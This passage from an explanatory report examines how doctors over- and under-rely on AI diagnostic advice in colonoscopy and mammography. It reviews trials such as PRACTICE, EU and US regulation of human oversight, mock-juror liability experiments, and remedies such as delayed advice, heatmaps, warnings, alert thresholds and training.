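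A lesion missed on a mammogram may already be cancer, so fewer errors can do more harm. Suppose five in 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses one of the five. In the Nottingham experiment, readers found 71% of the cancers missed by the software when working without it, but only 39% when using it. At those rates, relying on the software would cause readers to miss about one more cancer per 3,000 women. The real figure could be quite different, because the test set included many cases that the software got wrong. The software's correct marks would also help readers find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

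### The PRACTICE trial of leaving polyps in place

The PRACTICE trial (2025) tested whether endoscopists can safely leave tiny polyps in place after AI-assisted optical diagnosis. Researchers at four Italian centres randomly assigned 895 adults to two groups. In the first, endoscopists could leave polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon if they judged them harmless. In the second, they removed every polyp they found. Endoscopists in both groups used software for detection and diagnosis.

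PRACTICE was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether letting endoscopists leave polyps in place would lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by less than 10 percentage points compared with removing them all. The ADR was 44.7% with this strategy and 46.5% when endoscopists removed every polyp, a difference of −1.8 points. The confidence interval, −8.9 to 4.9, stayed within the 10-point margin, so the strategy met the test. The researchers reported no bleeding, perforation or other complications in either group.

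In *Artificial Intelligence for Leaving in Situ Colorectal Polyps*, Antonelli, Desideri and colleagues (2025) analysed the 847 patients with adequate bowel preparation. Endoscopists removed 1.48 polyps per patient when they could leave some in place and 2.98 when they could not. This is a reduction of about 50% in all removals, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in unnecessary ones. By the published counts, removals that yielded neither an adenoma nor a cancer fell by about 77%, from 2.0 to 0.5 per patient. Some of these removals may still have been worthwhile, because the polyps could include sessile serrated lesions.

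ADR is a weak measure of the leave-in-place strategy's safety, because it stays the same if an endoscopist removes one of a patient's adenomas and leaves another. Antonelli and colleagues partly address this by counting adenomas per patient. The counts were about equal, at 1.01 with the strategy and 0.96 without it, but the confidence interval still allows for 14% fewer adenomas with the strategy. ADR also leaves out sessile serrated lesions. The laboratory never examined the polyps left in place, so the number of adenomas among them is unknown.

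The margin was also generous. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 89 fewer patients per 1,000 would have a recorded adenoma. Even so, if each of those patients had one tiny adenoma, and one in 600 such adenomas became cancer, there would be about one cancer per 6,700 patients. The case for the strategy therefore depends more on how rarely tiny polyps become cancer than on the trial's ADR result.

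The trial also had no comparison group without the software, so it could not test whether endoscopists relied on the software appropriately. The endoscopists might have left the same polyps in place without its labels. They were also experienced, so the results may not apply to doctors who accept wrong labels more often. In live practice in Montreal, nearly a third of the "hyperplastic" labels that endoscopists accepted were wrong.

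### Evidence on cancer and death

Researchers do not yet know whether AI advice during colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Its effect on ADR suggests the benefit could be large. If each percentage-point rise in ADR lowered cancer risk by 3%, as in research from before AI, the eight-point rise in the pooled CADe trials would lower it by about 22%. But the additional adenomas may be less dangerous than those endoscopists find without help.

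Zhou describes a pooled analysis of advanced growths, which are the most closely linked to later cancer. In 22 trials with more than 19,000 patients, endoscopists found them in 12.7% of patients when using CADe and 11.5% without it, or about 12 more patients per 1,000. This absolute gain is much smaller than for all adenomas.

Trials in people with a positive stool test are less encouraging. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss an Italian trial of more than 1,000 people in which CADe increased detection of adenomas overall but not of advanced ones. CADILLAC, the largest trial in this group, also found no increase in advanced growths. Puig and Pellisé warn that finding more small adenomas could lead to many more follow-up colonoscopies with little effect on cancer.

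Two leading professional societies have responded differently to this uncertainty:

- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on CADe in its 2025 guideline. According to Zhou, it considered the evidence on long-term outcomes, such as cancer incidence and death, to be of very low certainty.
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour of CADe in 2025. It based this on randomised trials, computer simulations and patients' preferences. Puig and Pellisé report that it also acknowledged a limited and uncertain effect on cancer and a heavier burden of follow-up.

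Both societies consider the effect on cancer uncertain. They differ mainly on whether a possible small benefit justifies recommending the software.

Puig and Pellisé hope that large studies such as ACCEPT will show whether better detection prevents cancers and deaths. ACCEPT is the trial in which the Polish deskilling study took place. It could measure the net effect of CADe, but it would be much harder to work out how many cancers occurred because an endoscopist trusted CADe when it marked nothing on the screen.

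### Documented incidents

There are few documented cases of misplaced reliance on this kind of software harming an identifiable patient, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare. An adenoma can take years to become cancer, and by then nobody may know whether the software marked it or whether the endoscopist would have noticed it without help.

Reporting systems are also better suited to recording device faults than mistakes in using the devices. The FDA lists polyp detectors as ineligible for its summary reporting programme, so manufacturers have to report malfunctions individually. But a detector that misses a polyp has not necessarily malfunctioned, since no detector finds them all. If a doctor ignores a polyp that the software correctly marked, the software has not malfunctioned either.

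### Whether the doctor's final say makes the system safe

Regulations often leave the final decision to the doctor. For example, the US rule in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* defines this diagnostic software as an aid and leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinical user. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, objects that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

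Experiments support his objection, though they also show that doctors catch many of the AI's errors. In three experiments that recorded endoscopists' first judgments, the endoscopists usually kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they rejected most of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. Giving them the final say therefore let through some errors that the AI alone would have avoided. It also offered no protection when the endoscopist and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

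Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that giving doctors the final say offers the least protection when they are short of time, the task is demanding and the software seems authoritative. Hospitals often introduce AI because they are short of specialists, so these conditions may be common where they use it most. Gitau also expects doctors to become worse at spotting the software's errors as they hand routine work over to it.

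Time pressure had only a slight effect in the pathology experiment, and studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have produced conflicting results.

If the doctor's final say is an unreliable safeguard, it also seems unfair to hold the doctor responsible for every error. Olabintan, Fearnley and Iniesta (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility includes a doctor's duty to understand the software, use it properly and tell patients about it. Outcome responsibility is accountability after something goes wrong, which the developer and the hospital may share with the doctor.

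An endoscopist might leave a sessile serrated lesion in place because GI Genius labelled it "non-adenoma". If they knew that this class includes serrated lesions but didn't look for signs of one, they bear much of the responsibility. A hospital that never explained the class, or a developer that presented the label as meaning "harmless", shares the responsibility. According to Gitau, how to divide it is an unresolved legal and philosophical question.

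### European law on human oversight

The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
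- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output; and
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, limit how often users may accept wrong advice, or require developers to measure how often they do. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing most of the duty on developers, because automation bias can come from the setting in which people use a system as well as from its design. The analysis also finds that a requirement to make users aware of bias would be hard to enforce. A developer might try to meet it with a written warning, but an endoscopist who knows about automation bias can still miss a polyp that the AI did not mark.

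These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by a year because technical standards and enforcement bodies were not ready. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most diagnostic AI will then count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess it.

A model on sale before August 2028 will be exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

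Hospitals also have duties. The International Bar Association expects that those using high-risk devices will have to inform their staff about the requirements for human oversight. All organisations that provide or use AI must already support their staff in learning about it. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. Before then, organisations had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI.

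The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission can waive requirements that duplicate those in device law. It has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with a limited role for the AI Act. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had campaigned for a single set of rules and was disappointed when medical devices received no exemption this year.

### US device rules

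US rules for polyp detectors focus on testing and labelling. An order from the FDA (2023) placed these detectors in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers need the agency's clearance before selling one, which they usually get by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. AGORA's *Gastrointestinal lesion software detection system* summarises the conditions, which include clinical performance tests, summaries of the test results, instructions, and warnings, including the warning against over-reliance.

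In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support programs count as medical devices. US law exempts some of these programs, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images. CADe and CADx therefore remain regulated devices. The researcher Bill Lotter, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects little effect on "traditional radiology AI use cases".

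The revision matters more for programs that base their recommendations on other kinds of information, such as patient records. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency removed a discussion of automation bias from one of its four criteria for exemption. Products that encourage over-reliance may therefore meet that criterion more easily. However, the National Law Review reports that the agency will still consider the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under another criterion.

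### How jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

Doctors also have to consider how a court might judge them if they disagree with AI. A team that included Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

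Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the experiment. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors.

Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed it too, according to the podcast Code & Cure. AI could therefore make a radiologist's legal position worse without offering much help. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

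AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that information about the AI's error rates softened these judgments. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may have correctly dismissed dozens of false ones that week, but jurors who hear only about the correct mark may think ignoring it was obviously careless.

The order of reading also matters. In a later experiment described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury (AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The AI flagged the bleed in both versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the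 other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with its result.

Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, even though the missed bleed and the patient's injury were the same. They may have seen the first reading as a sign of care. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but may reduce radiology practices' liability.

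Both experiments used hypothetical cases. In a real trial, each side can call experts and question the other's account of the software, so the size of the effects may differ. The experiments also measured what jurors think, not whether fear of a lawsuit changes what doctors do. The closest evidence on doctors' behaviour comes from the brain aneurysm study, in which two of the nine radiologists expressed legal worries about ignoring the software's marks.

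The prospect of a lawsuit probably pushes doctors towards accepting positive advice. Suppose an endoscopist considers leaving an adenoma nine times as bad as a needless removal, and so removes polyps with more than a 10% chance of being adenomas. If the software labels a polyp "adenoma", and fear of a lawsuit makes leaving an adenoma seem 19 times as bad, the threshold drops to 5%. The endoscopist would then remove some polyps they would otherwise have left, even if the label had not changed how likely they thought the polyp was to be an adenoma.

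A "non-adenoma" label creates no similar pressure to leave a polyp in place. An endoscopist who removes a harmless polyp is unlikely to be sued unless the patient has a complication, but for one who leaves an adenoma, having agreed with the software may be little protection. Fear of liability could therefore lead endoscopists to accept wrong "adenoma" labels and reject correct "non-adenoma" labels, which would shrink the reduction in removals seen in PRACTICE.

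## Ways to improve how doctors use AI advice

Hospitals and software developers can delay AI advice, explain it, warn doctors about its errors or change how readily the software raises alerts. They can also train doctors differently or divide the work so that doctors decide less often whether to follow the AI.

Remedies for over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance. In the earlier example of 200 polyps, the endoscopist switched to the AI's answer correctly for 24 polyps and wrongly for five. A remedy that halved both numbers would prevent two or three mistakes caused by wrong advice but leave 12 of the endoscopist's own mistakes uncorrected. A good remedy therefore has to help doctors tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

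### Delaying the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think for themselves before adopting advice. Diagnostic software can do this by withholding its answer until the doctor has studied the image. The delay is meant to reduce over-reliance, especially anchoring, because the doctor forms a first impression before seeing the AI's answer.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested when to show the software's marks to people with no training in reading mammograms. Participants missed fewer cancers when they had to search each image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately, and they did not raise more false alarms. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to see the marks, and did so in only 34% of trials. Making advice optional may therefore lead people to neglect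 it.

Doctors who know that software will mark the image may also search it less carefully before the marks appear. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people looked at less of the image during this first search than when they had no software.

Delayed advice can also come too late to change a doctor's mind. In the three experiments that asked endoscopists for a first diagnosis, the endoscopists adopted correct advice that contradicted their diagnosis only about 40% of the time. Delay also did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice in the mammography study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Wrong suggestions misled them almost as often when shown after their own reading as when shown before it.

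The randomised FAIR study (NCT07158203) is meant to test delayed AI advice on polyp type. According to MedPath's *Optical Diagnosis of Neoplasia Using Artificial Intelligence*, 70 endoscopists will judge 100 videos, each 15 seconds long, of polyps of 5 mm or less. Half of the endoscopists will see labels from GI Genius throughout each video, and the other half will see them only in the last three seconds. Participants must have performed more than 100 colonoscopies, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Optical Diagnosis of Neoplasia Using Artificial Intelligence*, so relative beginners can take part.

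The researchers planned to finish FAIR by 1 December 2025 (Syfrah, 2025), but its registration has not changed since September 2025 and still lists it as not yet recruiting. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

FAIR's researchers hope the delay will reduce under-reliance by giving endoscopists time to think, so that they weigh the label instead of favouring their own view. Cognitive forcing is less commonly used for this purpose, and the delay could increase under-reliance if endoscopists settle on an answer during the first 12 seconds.

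The planned measures may not settle the question. The main outcome is sensitivity for neoplastic polyps (here, cancers, adenomas and serrated lesions) in high-confidence diagnoses. Sensitivity can rise simply because endoscopists call more polyps neoplastic, so specificity will matter just as much.

The researchers will measure reliance with a statistic called the criterion, or c, which describes how readily a person gives one answer rather than the other. An endoscopist who called nearly every polyp neoplastic would have an extreme score even if they ignored the labels. The endoscopists will give only one diagnosis per video, after seeing the label, so the researchers cannot calculate how often endoscopists changed their diagnosis to follow correct or wrong advice.

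GI Genius will process only the last three seconds of video for the delayed group, so it will base its label on fewer views of the polyp than it will for the other group. If the delayed group does worse, the cause could be the delay or the poorer advice.

During a live colonoscopy, delaying the AI's output works better for CADx than for CADe. An endoscopist can hold the camera on a polyp while waiting for CADx to label it, but a polyp they have not noticed may leave the screen before CADe's delayed box appears.

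### Explaining the advice

Explanations of the AI's advice are meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by helping doctors judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. In imaging, the explanation is often a heatmap that colours the areas that most influenced the software's output. If the colour falls on a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor has a reason to reject the advice.

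In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of error. With heatmaps, radiologists followed about 17% of the wrong AI suggestions they saw before making their own reading, down from 36.1% without them. When wrong suggestions came after their own reading, radiologists gave up a correct answer for about 17% of them, down from 33.9%.

This is encouraging, but the study was a simulation with only six radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three reading conditions as sequential and lists the heatmaps last, so the radiologists may have benefited from knowing the images better by then.

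The wrong suggestions may also have been easier to spot than real AI mistakes. If the researchers changed the AI's category but not the heatmap, the heatmap would still have reflected the original analysis and might have contradicted the new category. When software makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look more convincing.

Explanations do not always help doctors use AI advice well. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. It also cites a test in which some heatmap methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 out of 1 for locating abnormalities on chest X-rays. A doctor who used such a heatmap to check the AI could easily reject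 correct advice.

The benefit may also depend on the doctor's skill. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes another chest X-ray experiment led by Gaube, in which the AI's advice came with annotations on the image. Internal and emergency medicine physicians read the X-rays significantly better with this advice, while radiologists improved only slightly.

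Explanations can improve doctors' average accuracy while also leading them to accept more wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of its answers that doctors accept from 70% to 80%, for right and wrong answers alike. Doctors would then accept eight more correct answers and two more wrong ones. The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fit this pattern.

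Developers can also display the software's confidence level. Syfrah lists a randomised trial in Shanghai that compares CADx with and without a displayed probability.

### Warning doctors that the software makes mistakes

Warnings that AI can be wrong are meant to reduce over-reliance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested such warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. The researchers pasted images of real tumours onto normal mammograms, and red boxes marked some of the tumours and some healthy tissue.

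In each experiment, half the participants read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their dangers. The mild warning in the first experiment was that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The strong warning in the other two was that the boxes were often wrong and that participants should ignore them.

| Experiment | Mammograms with a tumour | Warning | Tumours missed when the box was in the wrong place | False alarms when a box marked healthy tissue |
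|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Mild | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 2 | 50% | Strong | Fewer with the warning | Fewer with the warning |
| 3 | 10% | Strong | No clear difference | Fewer with the warning |

The strong warning did not measurably increase the number of tumours participants missed when the box was in the right place. Participants who had read the warning still looked at the boxes, and wrong boxes still misled some of them. Kunar and Watson think this is because a bright red box attracts attention whether or not people want to look at it.

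The results are weaker evidence for warnings than they appear. Every group received a message, and in the second and third experiments the researchers told the comparison group to use the boxes. The difference could therefore be partly because praise for the software increased over-reliance. The evidence from the second experiment is also weak, since the researchers calculated that the data were only about twice as likely if the warning made a difference as if it made none.

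The third experiment most closely resembled screening, where cancers are rare. In that experiment, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Participants who received the warning were less willing to report a tumour, which would lower false alarms even without better judgment. However, they also became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, so caution alone doesn't explain the drop in false alarms.

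Radiologists may respond differently from the participants in the second experiment, who spent less than two seconds per mammogram on average and had no professional knowledge to rely on when they distrusted a box.

A hospital could not sensibly buy software and then tell its doctors to ignore it. The mild warning is closer to what a hospital or manufacturer might use, but it had no clear effect. This is some reason to doubt that the FDA's required warning against over-reliance will change much by itself.

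More specific warnings might work better. Kunar and Watson recommend training that shows when the software goes wrong, but they did not test it. For GI Genius, that could mean teaching endoscopists to doubt "non-adenoma" labels on flat, pale polyps.

Changing doctors' general attitude to AI looks less promising. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in errors between four groups that received different messages meant to influence their attitudes. However, a pilot study could easily miss a modest effect.

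Dratsch suggested to RSNA that doctors who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. But accountability could also make doctors more likely to accept the AI's positive findings, if they fear being blamed for ignoring one. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, paying radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change how the AI affected them.

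### Choosing the alert threshold

Detection software scores each suspicious area and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software mark more lesions, which helps doctors who rely too much on the absence of marks. It also produces more false marks, which can result in needless tests or lead doctors to ignore the marks.

The most sensitive software setting may not help endoscopists find the most polyps. In a hypothetical example, an endoscopist working alone would miss 20 polyps that appear on the screen. With a high threshold, the software marks 16 of them and draws few false boxes, so the endoscopist responds to 95% of the correct boxes and finds about 15 polyps. With a low threshold, the software marks 18 but draws more false boxes. The endoscopist tires of these, responds to only 75% of the correct boxes, and finds 13 or 14 polyps. The low threshold is better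 only if the endoscopist responds to more than about 84% of the correct boxes.

*A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* measured how often six versions and settings of CADe software drew false boxes. One product drew them on 1.2% of images at its balanced setting and 2.1% at its high setting, which would amount to about six and ten seconds of false boxes during an eight-minute withdrawal. The worst detector reached 5.6%, or about 27 seconds, so the choice of product can matter more than the setting. These figures do not show how endoscopists would respond to the boxes.

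The Nottingham researchers found that radiologists often overlooked cancers the AI had missed, and they recommended carefully choosing the threshold for marking suspicious areas, AuntMinnie reports. The AI marked areas scoring 10 or more out of 100, and a lower threshold might have marked some of the missed cancers. But the researchers tested only one threshold, so their experiment cannot show whether a lower one would have helped overall.

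Fewer false alarms could also make doctors more complacent, because endoscopists who see the software make few mistakes may trust it more when it marks nothing. Hospitals that change the threshold would therefore need to check whether doctors still find the lesions the software doesn't mark, as well as how they respond to the ones it does.

### The European training curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for AI in December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. It recommends that:

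- endoscopists have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI;
- they understand enough about AI to evaluate a product;
- educational programmes include practice with approved systems;
- endoscopists learn about the biases that lead to over-reliance and under-reliance;
- they learn not to base decisions exclusively on AI; and
- hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a system.

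Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each recommendation. This agreement shows strong professional support, but it does not show that the training works. Mori and colleagues found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally, and write that no study in endoscopy or elsewhere had tested training in how to interact with AI.

They also could not say whether trainees should start with AI immediately or first learn to work without it. In the Polish comparison, trainees who had used CADe went on to have higher detection rates than those who had not, but each group had only three trainees, which is too few to settle the question.

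The curriculum suggests a remedy for each bias, and some of these would be hard to combine. It recommends countering anchoring by giving endoscopists enough time to weigh the advice against their own view, but Mori and colleagues also note that colonoscopy depends on quick decisions. They recommend countering algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss an AI after seeing it err, by teaching endoscopists what to expect from each product. That seems more useful than general encouragement to trust AI, because it could help endoscopists recognise when the advice is likely to be wrong.

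Training could include feedback on past diagnoses. Introzzi and colleagues point out that an endoscopist who feels sure a polyp is an adenoma may never look at a laboratory report that contradicts the diagnosis. A hospital could show each endoscopist their first diagnosis, the AI's label and the laboratory result side by side. After enough polyps, endoscopists could see which kinds they tend to misjudge and which kinds the AI tends to misjudge. Whether this would improve their decisions is untested, and errors in the laboratory reports could mislead them.

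### Practice without AI and separate audits

In their letter about the Polish deskilling study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the software off. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees, along with formal skills assessments and teaching on serrated polyps. These measures target deskilling and the over-reliance that may lead to it.

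No trial has compared endoscopists who have scheduled practice without AI with those who don't, so the existing evidence is only indirect. After the Polish endoscopists began using AI, they still performed nearly half their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, switching the software off for some patients was not enough to prevent it. Endoscopists in Japan also alternated between aided and unaided work, and the researchers saw no clear decline.

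If computer-aided detection (CADe) works, doctors who practice without it on patients will detect fewer adenomas. About one more patient in 20 would have no adenoma detected, based on the Veterans Health Administration figures. Practicing on a simulator avoids this harm, but it may not exercise the same skills as a live examination.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because a combined detection rate could hide a decline in unaided skill if the software makes up for it. Mori and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need a period without AI to see how it affects endoscopists' skills, and that hospitals could consider withdrawing a system that causes harm.

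Separate audits of unaided examinations would be more useful for departments than for individual endoscopists. An endoscopist with a true detection rate of 35% who performs 60 unaided examinations in a year could score between 23% and 47% by chance. With 1,000 examinations across a department, the range narrows to about 32% to 38%. The department would also need to choose the unaided examinations at random, or differences between patients could look like differences in skill.

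To learn whether endoscopists accept wrong CADx labels or reject correct ones, the hospital would also need to record the endoscopist's first and final diagnoses, the label and the laboratory result, because detection rates do not measure this.

### Separating the roles of doctors and AI

Hospitals can also give doctors and AI different tasks, so that doctors don't have to decide whether to rely on AI advice in some cases. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed three ways to do this in a 2025 editorial, summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). The last column below adds how doctors could still rely on AI too much or too little.

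| Model | Division of work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI prepares material such as a summary of the patient's records, then the radiologist interprets the scan | The radiologist trusts an incomplete or wrong summary |
| Doctor first | The radiologist interprets the scan, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up | The radiologist signs the draft without checking it |
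| Case allocation | The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest | The AI clears a scan with a cancer, and no doctor looks at it |

A hospital could switch between ways of dividing work between AI and doctors. In one of Rajpurkar's examples, AI reviews a trauma centre's chest X-rays first overnight, but doctors read them first when teaching residents.

Case allocation, which divides cases between doctors and the AI, is the most far-reaching change because for some patients no doctor has to decide whether to follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar approach based on their chest X-ray experiment. But the hospital must rely on the AI to identify which cases it can handle, and software that is well calibrated at one hospital can be overconfident at another.

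The proposal could also affect training. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that when AI moves urgent scans to the top of the list, trainees lose the chance to assess them without a hint. If AI also cleared most normal scans, trainees would see fewer examples of healthy anatomy.

Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. The editorial argues for separating the roles of doctors and AI but does not test the idea, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

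*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a breast-screening simulation, based on more than 280,000 mammograms, in which AI acted as the second reader and another person read a mammogram only when AI disagreed with the first reader. This maintained screening performance and removed up to 87% of second readings by people. Because the simulation used past readings, it cannot show whether radiologists would become less careful if they knew that AI was the second reader.

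In a prospective study, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's result was used only if they agreed not to recall the woman. If the AI flagged her mammogram, another reader made the final decision. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. It can catch cancers that both radiologists miss, but it saves no reading time, and the final reader still has to decide whether the AI is right.

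The closest test in colonoscopy is the Montreal trial of AI working alone, where the AI did better on follow-up intervals, although Rex's objection may explain much of the difference. Mori and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of patients accepted optical diagnosis with CADx, so patients may be open to greater use of AI in diagnosis. Finding polyps is harder to hand over to AI because the software can only search the parts of the bowel that the endoscopist brings into view.
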